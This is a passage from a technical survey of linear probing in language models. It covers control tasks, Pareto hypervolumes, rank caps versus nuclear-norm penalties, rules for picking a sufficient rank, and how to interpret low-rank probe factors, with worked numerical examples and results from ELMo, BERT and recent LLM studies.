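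Control accuracy also depends on the activations. With the same default linear probe, it is 65.2% on ELMo's second layer, 71.2% on the first and 75.7% on an untrained network built on ELMo's word vectors. This range is wider than the effect of the rank cap. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the same issue after its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on a control task. If the probe alone determined control accuracy, it should learn the task from any representation. Low selectivity may therefore mean only that the layer makes words easy to identify.

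*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike language. A part-of-speech tagger has to label "love" a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but a control task gives it the same label every time. The best model for a control task memorises each word's label and guesses the most frequent label for new words.

### Accuracy at every level of complexity

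Selectivity compares two accuracies at one chosen setting. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues instead compare representations across the whole range of probe complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The hypervolume summarises the frontier as the area under the curve of best accuracy at each complexity.

Suppose four probes have ranks of 1, 2, 5 and 8 and accuracies of 60%, 80%, 78% and 90%. The third probe is not on the frontier, because the second probe is simpler and more accurate. If the maximum rank is 10, the area is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 7.2, or 0.72 after dividing by 10. The nuclear norm has no natural maximum, so Pimentel and colleagues cut it off at 400. They recommend publishing the curves along with the hypervolume.

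They studied Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish, and two tasks. One was to predict a word's part of speech, and the other was to name the grammatical relation between two given words. For every combination of language, task and representation, they trained 50 linear probes with a nuclear-norm penalty and 50 with a rank cap. They compared BERT (and, for English, its relatives ALBERT and RoBERTa) with three representations that ignore context:

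- fastText, which gives each word one pretrained vector;
- random vectors, one fixed vector per word type;
- "one-hot" vectors, which identify the word and nothing else.

They report that in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot vectors gave higher part-of-speech accuracy than BERT at every nuclear norm. In English, one-hot vectors were best for simple probes and ALBERT was best for complex ones. Taken at face value, this would mean that vectors with no information about context represent parts of speech better than BERT does.

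The hypervolumes for part of speech make the result look less dramatic:

| Language | BERT, norm | fastText, norm | One-hot, norm | BERT, rank | fastText, rank | One-hot, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| English | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Finnish | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Marathi | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
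| Turkish | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

One-hot vectors have a smaller area than BERT in every language, so they cannot beat it at every norm on their own. The claim can hold only for one-hot vectors and fastText together, with one-hot vectors ahead at low norms and fastText ahead at higher ones. When rank measures complexity, BERT also overtakes fastText in Basque and Finnish.

The nuclear norm is a doubtful measure for this comparison because the representations differ in scale. It also favours the one-hot vectors, because Pimentel and colleagues trained them along with the probe but penalised only W, so training can lower the penalty by enlarging the vectors. Rank avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on scale.

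### Why simple probes reward word identity

One-hot vectors have an advantage at low complexity partly because of their scale and partly because each word type has its own coordinate, which lets the input factor B place every word at any point. Even a rank-one probe with biases can therefore put each word in the interval of its most common tag, and so act as a dictionary from words to tags.

A dictionary that gives each word its most common tag in the training data does well on part-of-speech tagging. Pimentel and colleagues found that it tagged 72% of test words correctly in Marathi and 83–87% in the other four languages. A similar lookup for grammatical relations got 58–68% right. BERT's activations for a word vary with context, and a linear probe cannot change where it maps one word without also moving others, so it may need more directions to match the dictionary.

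Their remedy is to choose harder tasks. They had probes reconstruct the full dependency tree of a sentence, using small nonlinear networks followed by a bilinear score. To measure complexity, they shuffled the labels and recorded how accurately a probe of the same design could fit them in training. The hypervolumes below use this measure for both tasks:

| Language | Part of speech, fastText | Part of speech, BERT | Parsing, fastText | Parsing, BERT |
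|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

BERT's lead over fastText grows from 0.04 to 0.17 in English and from nothing to 0.13 in Finnish, but fastText stays slightly ahead in Marathi. The remedy also fails for very simple probes. When Pimentel and colleagues used linear probes with a nuclear-norm penalty for parsing, one-hot vectors again gave the best results at low norms. A harder task makes context more valuable, but a tightly restricted probe may still be unable to use that context.

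### Limiting the family or biasing the model

Pimentel and colleagues distinguish two ways of making a probe simpler. A rank cap limits the model family, which is the set of functions that training could produce. A nuclear-norm penalty leaves the family unchanged but biases training towards some functions in it. A penalised probe can still reach any W if the data provide enough evidence, while a rank-5 probe is limited to five directions however much data it is trained on. Selectivity and shuffled labels estimate the capacity of a family under particular training settings.

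The solution to the convex penalised problem also minimises the loss among all matrices whose nuclear norm is no larger than its own. The penalty therefore acts like a hard limit on the norm, but the limit depends on the data and the labels. The same λ generally leads to different norms on the real task and the control task, so a researcher measuring selectivity has to decide whether to compare the two probes at equal λ or at equal norm.

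### Five directions out of thousands

Limiting a probe to rank 5 does not prevent it from memorising a small dataset when activations have 4,096 coordinates. Even a rank-one probe with biases can fit arbitrary labels when there are no more examples than coordinates. The cap limits how many directions the probe uses, but training still fits each direction to the labels in a 4,096-dimensional space.

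The same limit applies to word types if a word's activation hardly varies with context. A rank-one probe could then memorise arbitrary labels for about 4,000 words, however often each one occurs. The few thousand most common words account for most word occurrences in English text, so the probe's control accuracy could be high.

For larger datasets, probes can be compared roughly by their number of free parameters. With 45 classes, a rank-5 probe on 4,096 coordinates has 20,680 free parameters in W, almost twice as many as Hewitt and Liang's (2019) rank-10 probe on ELMo's 1,024 coordinates. Matching their parameter count would take a rank of 2 or 3. A rank that made a probe selective on ELMo can therefore be too high for a wider model.

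With two classes the rank cap has no effect, but the labellings a probe can fit can be counted exactly. A linear probe can perfectly fit half of all possible labellings when there are twice as many examples as adjustable weights, counting any bias, and the examples are in general position. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained two-class probes for concepts such as ambition on current open models. Their ambition dataset has about 8,300 training examples, and the Llama-3-8B probe has 4,096 weights. By the same count, this probe could perfectly fit about one in eight random labellings.

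Abdelwahab and colleagues also tried a much stricter limit, training the probe on only a few principal components of the activations, computed from separate texts without concept labels. At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, accuracy was 74% with 20 components, 78% with 40 and 80% with 80, compared with 91% for the full activation. A probe with 80 weights can fit only half of the random labellings of 160 examples, so it cannot memorise random labels for thousands of examples. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses 64 random projections in a similar way. Fixing the directions before training limits memorisation far more than only capping their number, but it also discards real signal, so the 11 points lost with 80 components do not show how much of the full probe's accuracy came from memorisation.

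The nuclear-norm penalty can prevent memorisation where a rank cap fails. For example, a dataset might have 4,000 examples in two equally common classes, with 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates that have a variance of one within each class, and class means two units apart along one direction. W becomes zero when λ reaches about 4,020 with the real labels, but at about 2,860 with random labels, because the two class means then nearly coincide. At λ = 3,000, the penalised probe therefore learns something from the real labels and nothing from the random ones, while a rank-one probe without a penalty can fit both perfectly.

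This protection is weaker against a word-type control task. Random labels for separate examples largely average out, but all occurrences of a common word move the mean of its assigned class in the same direction. The probe can therefore still memorise common words under the penalty, and memorising these words raises accuracy most.

### Control tasks on current models

Some recent studies still use Hewitt and Liang's design. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used word-type control tasks for 12 properties in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, two small open language models. For properties of word pairs and triples, each distinct pair or triple had its own random value. Their probes had no rank cap.

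They also trained a probe to predict whether the next verb will be singular or plural. It reached 93% accuracy, but a baseline that used only the last token before the verb reached 84.7%, and always guessing the more common answer gave 66.9%. That token's identity alone accounts for about two thirds of the probe's gain over guessing.

Wang and colleagues apply the control to the readout subspace as well as to accuracy. They measure how much of the language model's loss gradient falls within a probe's subspace, relative to a random subspace of equal rank, and subtract the same measure for the control probe. When they trained part-of-speech probes on as little as 1/64 of the data, the peak of the raw measure rose to 1.7–3.1 times its full-data value, while the peak of the difference stayed at 0.98–1.14 times its full-data value.

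*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's chain of thought will succeed, and success is more common at early positions. One control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so position is the only useful information left to the probe. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. Probes trained on the real labels score higher than this control by an average of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

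Other work defines control tasks more loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a control task as random labels assigned to inputs, and Ferreira and colleagues' toolkit generates such labels by default. If every example has its own random label, memorising the training set cannot help on new examples, so held-out accuracy should be at chance for any probe, however flexible. Selectivity is then just real-task accuracy minus chance. Abdelwahab and colleagues found that accuracy dropped to about 50% when they randomised the training labels, and took this as evidence that their probes had not learned the concepts themselves. But a probe that had memorised every training label would also score about 50% on new examples. The same problem affects *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which assigns a random answer to each question put to vision-language models.

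Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Do Transformers Encode a Foundational Ontology?*, give numbers that fit this explanation. They used the toolkit to train 50 nuclear-norm probes each for BERT and RoBERTa, with six classes of word meaning. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives a control accuracy of 14–22% for the linear probes, where chance is 17%. Control accuracy for their nonlinear probes is as high as 37%, which is higher than a probe should reach on independent random labels. Perhaps some examples appeared in both the training and test sets.

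Random labels assigned separately to each example do measure a probe's capacity if the researcher scores the probe on its training set, as Pimentel and colleagues did. Training accuracy on real labels is uninformative because high-dimensional activations are easy to separate. *RAPTOR* (2026) found that a linear classifier could perfectly fit the real training labels in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 probes fitted their training sets almost perfectly, but 426 of them failed on test data. The paper describes this as the problem control tasks were designed to detect, though the held-out test had already revealed it.

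Researchers can also prevent word-level memorisation by testing only on words that do not occur in the training data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does this with probes that count letters, and argues that this split makes a control task unnecessary. But new words can still share word pieces with the training words, and a linear probe could learn a letter count for each piece. To rule this out, the training and test words would also have to share no pieces.

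## Finding the smallest rank that is enough

A probe's sufficient rank is the smallest r at which it predicts held-out data about as well as the best probe of any rank. To find it, a researcher trains probes at a range of ranks and decides how far below the best performance is acceptable. Common rules for making this decision give sufficient ranks from about 3 to 7 on the made-up data below.

### The sweep

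1. Divide the labelled activations into training, development and test sets.
2. Train a probe at every rank from 1 to K − 1, or to the smaller of K and d if the outputs are numbers.
3. Plot performance on the development set against rank.
4. Take the smallest rank whose performance is within a stated tolerance of the best, and report its performance on the test set.

Each rank needs its own penalty. With a single fixed penalty, higher-rank probes may overfit, and the curve of performance against rank then peaks at a rank that has no special meaning. *Regularized Reduced Rank Regression for mixed predictor and response variables* (2025) chooses a penalty for each candidate rank by cross-validation, typically with five or ten folds.

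*Grounding Probes* (2026) gives an example from hallucination detection, in which the probe could read only a limited number of principal components. At the default penalty, test performance peaked at or near 512 components, which made the reduction look necessary. With a cross-validated penalty the curve was flat, and the full activations did slightly better for all but the smallest model. The peak reflected weak regularisation, not the dimension of the property. (These probes have two classes, so W had rank one throughout, but the same mistake is possible in a rank sweep.)

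### One curve, several answers

Suppose a least-squares probe is trained to predict one-hot labels for nine equally common classes from 9,000 examples, each with 1,024 activation coordinates. Ten-fold cross-validation gives the accuracies below, with a standard error of about 0.5 points. The last row lists the singular values of the uncapped probe's fitted outputs, Ŷ.

| Rank r | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
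|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy (%) | 20 | 41 | 56 | 62 | 64.0 | 64.6 | 64.8 | 64.5 |
| r-th singular value of Ŷ | 30 | 26 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 9.5 | 9 | 8.5 |

| Rule | Requirement | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 64.8% | 7 |
| One standard error | at least 64.3% | 6 |
| 99% of the peak | at least 64.2% | 6 |
| Tolerance of one point | at least 63.8% | 5 |
| 95% of the peak | at least 61.6% | 4 |
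| Tolerance of five points | at least 59.8% | 4 |
| Rank selection criterion | singular values above 9.8 | 5 |
| 95% of singular-value energy | sum of squares | 7 |
| 90% of singular-value energy | sum of squares | 5 |
| Entropy effective rank | none | 5.4 |
| Participation ratio | none | 4.3 |
| Stable rank | none | 2.8 |

**Rules based on held-out performance.** Choosing the rank with the highest accuracy is unstable because ranks 6, 7 and 8 are within 0.3 points of one another, and a new split of the data could favour any of them. Wu and Pillow describe an alternative that neuroscientists have used on brain recordings, which is to choose the smallest rank whose score is within one standard error of the maximum. This choice varies less between splits, but it depends on the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, the same curve would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the rule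 would choose rank 5.

A fixed tolerance doesn't have this problem, but someone has to choose it, and the choice can matter a great deal when the curve rises slowly. *State of Mind* (2026), which models brain recordings, fitted linear probes to the leading principal components of a 2,048-dimensional state. On two tasks, 12 components recovered half of the full probe's score and 48 recovered 80%. Recovering 90% took 96 components on one task and 128 on the other.

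**The rank selection criterion.** Bunea and colleagues proposed a rule for least-squares probes that needs no held-out data. It minimises

‖Y − XWᵀ‖² + μr

Raising the rank by one reduces the squared error by the square of the next singular value of Ŷ and increases the penalty by μ. The best rank is therefore the number of singular values above √μ. The threshold should be just above what noise alone could produce. For independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ, the largest singular value of the noise in Ŷ averages at most

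σ(√K + √q)

where q is the rank of X. In the example, the residuals suggest a σ of about 0.28, so the threshold is 0.28 × (3 + 32) = 9.8 and five singular values exceed it. The other three are about as large as noise would make them.

Bunea and colleagues prove that the criterion selects the true rank with high probability if every non-zero singular value of the noise-free outputs is more than twice the threshold. Twice the threshold is about 20 here, so the guarantee doesn't cover the fourth and fifth directions. The threshold of 9.8 is also rough, because the errors of one-hot labels are neither independent nor equally variable. When there are no more examples than coordinates, Ŷ usually equals Y, so there are no residuals for estimating σ. Bunea and colleagues also found that the nuclear-norm penalty gave similar prediction error to their criterion but kept far more directions unless they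 corrected it.

**Rules based on the singular values alone.** The energy rule takes the smallest rank whose singular values account for a set share of the sum of squares. At 95% it keeps seven directions in the example, two of which are probably noise. Effective rank replaces the cutoff with a continuous count. Let pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ² be the share of direction i. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, use two such counts:

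entropy effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

participation ratio = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

Both equal r when r directions have equal shares, and fall as the shares become less equal. Some definitions use plain singular values instead of their squares, which would raise the entropy effective rank in the example from 5.4 to 7.1. The stable rank divides the sum of squares by the largest square. *GRADE* (2026) chose it for gradients because noise near the cutoff can change the count of non-zero singular values.

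Papers use "effective rank" for different quantities. Bunea and colleagues use it for the number of noise-free singular values above their threshold. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) uses it for the energy rule, and reports a value of 1 at 95% energy for its harmfulness classifiers in all but one layer. For new classifiers trained after the original directions were removed from the activations, the value was above 1 in every layer at 95% energy and 1 in every layer at 84%. A value of 1 does not show that one direction is enough to tell the subconcepts apart, because detectors for related harms may share a large component, and the differences between them may have little energy.

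An energy rule can greatly overestimate the rank a map needs, and so can a performance curve based on truncation. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) trained linear maps that make GPT-2 Small's intermediate activations readable by its output layer. For a map trained without a rank limit, the best rank-64 approximation to its learned change kept only 59% of the energy and raised the prediction error by 54%. But a map trained at rank 64 from the start had an error within 7% of the unlimited map's.

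### Ranks in ELMo and BERT

Hernandez and Andreas carried out the founding study of sufficient rank in 2021. They used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with grammatical annotations, and three tasks:

- predict a word's part of speech, from 45 tags;
- predict the grammatical relation between two linked words, from 45 labels;
- find the word on which a given word depends (the dependency edge).

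Each task had a control version with arbitrary labels. The activations came from ELMo (1,024 coordinates) and BERT-base (768 coordinates). Layer 0 is the word embedding, before any processing of context. Hernandez and Andreas tried every rank from 1 to 32, then only 64, 128, 256 and so on, and chose the smallest rank whose accuracy was within 0.05 of the best. An entry of 256 therefore means that rank 128 was too low.

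| Activations | Part of speech | Control | Relation | Control | Edge | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 0 | 6 | 256 | 5 | 512 | 11 | 13 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 5 | 256 | 3 | 512 | 13 | 17 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 6 | 256 | 4 | 256 | 21 | 23 |
| BERT, layer 0 | 4 | 26 | 6 | 256 | 13 | 7 |
| BERT, layer 1 | 5 | 128 | 6 | 256 | 17 | 9 |
| BERT, layer 4 | 6 | 128 | 5 | 256 | 13 | 10 |
| BERT, layer 8 | 7 | 256 | 5 | 64 | 13 | 12 |
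| BERT, layer 12 | 10 | 256 | 6 | 24 | 20 | 11 |

These ranks are for a small nonlinear network that read the projected activations. A linear softmax probe may need more directions to reach the same accuracy, because it gives each class a single convex region. Hernandez and Andreas trained linear probes only at the ranks in the table and with no limit on rank, so they did not find the smallest ranks that are enough for linear probes.

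The contrast between real and control tasks is large for parts of speech. In ELMo's first layer, five dimensions gave 93% accuracy on the real tags, while the control task needed 256 dimensions for 88%. According to the paper's text, the ranks are below 10 for parts of speech and below 21 for edges, but the maxima in its table are 10 and 21. For edges, the control needs only slightly more dimensions than the real task in ELMo, and fewer in every BERT layer. Hernandez and Andreas suggest that the edge control is too easy because it has only three possible answers.

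A low rank can also mean that the probe learned very little. The control for grammatical relations needs 24 dimensions in BERT's last layer, far fewer than in the early layers, but its accuracy there is only 20%. A five-point tolerance is a large share of such a low score, so the rule stops early. A tolerance set as a percentage of the improvement over guessing would be fairer across tasks.

The same caution applies to BERT with random weights. For parts of speech in layer 1, the untrained network needed 14 dimensions and the trained one needed 5. For edges, the number of dimensions the untrained network needed fell from 18 at the input to 6 in the last layer, where the trained network needed 20. But accuracy in that layer was 36% without training and 76% with it, so the lower rank is not evidence of a more compact encoding.

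### Labels, rare classes and restarts

The label set limits the answer before training begins. A linear softmax probe never needs more than K − 1 directions, so merging 28 emotions into four sentiments lowers the maximum from 27 to 3. In BERT's last layer, Hernandez and Andreas needed three dimensions to tell six verb tags apart and four for four noun tags, compared with ten for all 45 tags. (For these smaller tasks they required 95% accuracy, which they considered equivalent to the five-point tolerance.)

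Some researchers set the size of the subspace from the number of labels. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) gave each of their BERT probes one dimension per class. This makes sense for comparing tasks over the course of training, which was their aim, but the dimension is not a finding about the network because the number of classes determines it.

When classes are imbalanced, the smallest rank that is enough can depend on the performance measure. In the earlier example with one rare class, rank one is enough under a five-point tolerance on overall accuracy, even though the rank-one probe never predicts the rare class. Average recall across classes rises from 65% at rank one to 97% at rank two, so the same tolerance on average recall requires rank two.

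Averages over classes are noisier, however. Iyer and colleagues used 36,308 Reddit comments, of which 12,823 are neutral and only 39 express grief. Their test set, 15% of the data, has about six grief examples. Classifying one of them differently changes recall for grief by 17 points and average recall over the 28 classes by 0.6 points, which could be enough to change the chosen rank. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attribute the higher variation in their semantic tagging task to its many small classes.

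Random variation between runs can also make the chosen rank too low, because the rule stops at the first rank that passes. Suppose the true accuracies at ranks 4, 5 and 6 are all half a point below the threshold, and each measurement has an independent standard error of half a point. The chance that at least one rank passes is about 40%. Using several restarts per rank or requiring all higher ranks to pass too would reduce this risk. Hernandez and Andreas trained one probe per setting, so a difference of one dimension between neighbouring layers in their table may be due to chance.

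Restarts may matter even more for effective rank. *The Gradient Does Not See Rank* (2026) trained GPT-2 Small with three random seeds to pass information through a small matrix, and found that accuracy did not track the matrix's rank. If the loss hardly depends on some directions, their singular values may largely reflect chance differences between training runs.

### No more signal or no more data?

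A performance curve can flatten because the remaining directions carry no information about the property, or because there are too few examples to estimate them. Bunea and colleagues give a bound that separates the two effects. The expected squared error of a rank-r estimate of the noise-free outputs is, up to a constant factor, at most

Σ dⱼ² (over all j > r) + σ²r(K + q)

where dⱼ is the j-th singular value of the noise-free outputs. The first term is the signal that the cap discards, and the second is the cost of estimating r directions from noisy data. As a rough rule, a direction is worth adding only if its dⱼ² exceeds σ²(K + q).

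In the example, this threshold is 0.28² × 1,033, or about 81. A direction with d = 6 has d² = 36, so including it would probably make predictions worse. With four times as many examples from the same source, d doubles to 12 and d² rises to 144, while the threshold stays the same. The direction is now worth including, so the best rank rises even though neither the network nor the property has changed.

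Repeating the sweep with a quarter, a half and all of the training data can show whether the amount of data limits the chosen rank. If the rank keeps rising, data is still the limit, and the result is a lower bound. If the rank and the best accuracy both level off, the limit is more likely a lack of signal. The test set should stay the same size throughout, particularly with the one-standard-error rule.

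Small samples are a problem for energy rules too. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) estimated how many directions hold 95% of the energy of a model's gradients, using only 200 text samples for each estimate. It found about 96 directions for Mistral-7B, 100 for Qwen3-14B and 107 for DeepSeek-R1-14B. When the study split such a set of samples in half, the leading 128-dimensional subspaces of the two halves did not match. It therefore treats the three figures as descriptions of the sample, not properties of the models.

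Even with unlimited data, a flat curve means only that further directions add nothing to those already chosen. Other directions may carry copies of the same information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested two small models whose activations have 768 coordinates, repeatedly erasing the directions a probe used and training a new one. After up to 256 erasures, the probe had fallen to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. The smallest number of directions a probe needs can therefore be far below the number that carry the property.

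### Measurements on larger models

Some recent papers take the rank from earlier work instead of measuring how small it can be. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) both train probes whose distances between words approximate distances in a syntax tree, and both fix the rank at 64, following Hewitt and Manning's 2019 protocol.

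Iyer and colleagues report a quantity called k95 that is easy to mistake for a rank. It is the smallest number of clusters whose agreement with the labels reaches 95% of its maximum, when an algorithm groups the activations without seeing the labels. Across seven instruction-tuned models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, k95 is 13–17 for 28 emotion categories, 3–6 for seven broader families and 2–4 for four sentiments. The number of clusters doesn't determine the rank, since 15 clusters can all lie along one line. The paper's appendix on linear probes makes confusion more likely by referring readers to the k95 table for its probe scores.

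Iyer and colleagues also reported a measure closer to rank. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the mean of the 28 averages, and found an entropy effective rank of roughly 8–12, out of a possible 27. This describes how the class averages are spread out, not how many directions a probe needs to distinguish the classes. The average for grief comes from only 39 comments but counts as much as the average for neutral, so noise in the rare classes may have raised the result. Their linear probes had no rank cap, so the study doesn't show what rank is enough for emotion.

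*Beyond Language* (2026) tests subspaces of different sizes, extracted from the averages for each concept, in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. It measures how well similarities within each subspace match the concepts. For Llama-3.1-8B, this correlation was 0.265 with one dimension, 0.354 with five, 0.368 with ten and 0.374 with 17, the largest number tested. Of the sizes tested, 8 is the smallest that meets a 95% rule and 14 the smallest that meets a 99% rule. Probes on ten dimensions were also 8–20 points more accurate than probes on the full activations. That suggests the full probes were overfitting, and a better-tuned penalty might have closed much of the gap, as it did in *Grounding Probes*.

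A single linear probe for a two-class property has rank at most one, so a higher dimension count must measure something else. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found scores of 0.61–0.80 with one dimension and above 0.90 with five or more, across four models. If the probe is linear, it still combines those five dimensions into one direction, and the count is how many dimensions it needed to choose from. A permutation test in two of the models, with 4 and 27 billion parameters, found no more subspace structure than chance would produce. The paper concludes that the probe was adding up many weak cues. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that the correctness of a model's answers lies in a subspace of 2–8 dimensions across eleven models, but that comparing an activation with two class averages is enough to detect correctness.

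In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) measured how many dimensions the model itself needs to keep. They asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B whether short arguments were logically valid. At a given layer, they replaced the part of the activation outside a chosen subspace with its average value, then ran the remaining layers. They trained the subspace to preserve the model's original output, and repeated this for different ranks at 15 depths. The rank needed generally fell with depth. Two of 4,096 dimensions were enough at layer 22 of Qwen, and one of 3,840 was enough at layer 21 of Gemma.

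These ranks are upper bounds, because training might have missed a smaller subspace that works. They also depend on the task. The answer here is either "valid" or "invalid", and one direction can encode it once the model has computed it. Linear probes could decode validity almost perfectly by layer 21 in Qwen and layer 24 in Gemma, close to the layers with the smallest subspaces. The ranks of 1 and 2 may therefore describe the model's answer more than the reasoning that produced it.

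Some readouts have a higher rank. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, built linear maps for Llama-2-7B by summing the weights of 80 attention heads. The maps had full rank, but truncating them to 256 of 4,096 dimensions did not reduce their accuracy on word analogies. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), a trained probe reached 85% accuracy after truncation to rank 80 and needed rank 120 to reach 99%. Both studies truncated existing matrices, so a map or probe trained at a fixed rank might reach the same accuracy with fewer directions.

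## What the learned low-rank factor says about geometry

A rank sweep gives the number of directions a probe needs. Researchers often also interpret the directions, treating each row of B as a feature of the network, or the positions of the classes in A as showing how the network organises the property. Some of these interpretations are sound, but others depend on arbitrary details of training.

### What a change of factors preserves

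As noted earlier, AM⁻¹ and MB give the same W as A and B for any invertible M. The centred three-class probe from the first section has the factors on the left. Taking M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) gives the pair on the right:

```
[  1   1 ]                      [  1   0 ]
[  1  −1 ]  [ 1  −1   2 ]       [  1  −2 ]  [ 2   0   2 ]
[ −2   0 ]  [ 1   1   0 ]       [ −2   2 ]  [ 1   1   0 ]
```

In the right-hand factorization, the logit of class 1 depends only on the direction (2, 0, 2), so a researcher might take that row for a detector of class 1. In the left-hand one, the same logit depends equally on both rows, neither of which is (2, 0, 2). Two training runs could end with these two pairs of factors and make identical predictions. Weight decay on both factors limits M to rotations and reflections, but even a rotation mixes the rows.

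The distances between classes in A change as well:

| Classes | A on the left | A on the right | Rows of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 1 and 3 | 3.16 | 3.61 | 7.48 |
| 2 and 3 | 3.16 | 5 | 7.48 |

Class 3 is equally far from the other two classes on the left, but closer to class 1 on the right. Every choice of M still preserves which classes lie on a common line or plane, which class lies between two others, and which differences between classes are parallel.

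A standard form based on the singular value decomposition of the centred matrix, W = UΣVᵀ, removes the freedom. It uses A = UΣ and B = Vᵀ, keeping only the r non-zero singular values. The rows of B are then orthogonal unit vectors, and the distances between the rows of A equal those between the rows of W. In the example, B has the rows (1, −1, 2)/√6 and (1, 1, 0)/√2, and the classes are at (2.45, 1.41), (2.45, −1.41) and (−4.90, 0). If the singular values are distinct, this form is unique apart from signs. If two are nearly equal, a small change in the data can rotate the corresponding rows of B towards each other's directions, so the subspace and the distances between classes are safer to report than individual rows.

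The standard form still depends on the coordinates of the activations, which a network's behaviour does not determine. In Lee and Kondor's result, identical outputs determine the activations only up to an invertible linear map. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of result to language models of different widths. If two models give the same next-token probabilities, their final activations match up to an invertible linear map once projected onto the part that affects those probabilities. Outside that part, the models can differ freely. Even inside it, the seven days of the week might form a circle in one model and an ellipse in the other. Such a map preserves straight lines, parallels and rank, but not lengths or angles. Lee and Kondor show that it does not preserve sparsity either, because the number of non-zero entries depends on the basis.

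### Principal angles

Principal angles compare the readout subspaces of two probes trained on the same activations. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be d × r matrices whose columns are orthogonal unit vectors spanning the two subspaces. The singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the r principal angles. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions orthogonal to those already chosen.

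Suppose the first probe is the one above and the second has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The cosines are 1 and 0.82, so the angles are 0° and 35°. One angle had to be zero because two planes in three dimensions always share a line. Comparing the probes row by row would be misleading, because a third probe with the first probe's rows in the opposite order has the same subspace as the first, but the cosine between their corresponding rows is zero.

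A common summary of overlap is the mean squared cosine, which is 0.83 for the first two probes. Its expected value for two random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space is r/d. That is about 0.001 for five directions out of 4,096, but 0.5 for five out of ten, so a value of 0.5 would be strong evidence that the subspaces are related in the first case but no evidence in the second.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, used this summary alongside a comparison of relative positions. They gave models such as Llama-3.1 70B a few examples of descriptions paired with words, then a new description, and recorded the activation just before the answer. They then looked for a subspace shared by the layers from the middle of the model onward. Within it, the arrangement of the concepts, measured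 by their pairwise similarities, stayed almost the same from layer to layer, while the directions that span the subspace changed gradually. The method itself produces some of this agreement, because it searches for directions on which the layers agree.

Principal angles between subspaces learned from different models mean little, because the models' coordinates have no natural correspondence. The relative positions of the classes are easier to compare, though the distances between them depend on each model's scaling.

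### Rank and the dimension of a property

A probe's rank can differ from the dimension of the property it predicts, whether "dimension" means how many numbers are needed to specify the property or how many activation directions carry it.

Suppose each of fifty coordinates holds the same two-class label, +1 or −1, plus independent noise with a variance of 4, so the coordinates are correlated. The sign of any one coordinate matches the label 69% of the time, and the sign of their sum matches it 99.98% of the time. The probe has rank one, like every two-class probe, even though all fifty coordinates contain information about the label.

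If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius one, a single angle specifies the day, but the readout needs two directions to keep neighbouring days well apart. With the best choice of a single direction, the days project to seven different positions on a line, in the order Thursday, Friday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Sunday, Monday. A rank-one probe with biases can separate them if there is very little noise. The smallest gap is only 0.19, compared with 0.87 between neighbours on the circle, so moderate noise makes the second direction necessary. Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, whose probes for tree structure are discussed below, cite work from 2024 and 2025 that found circles and helices in language-model activations.

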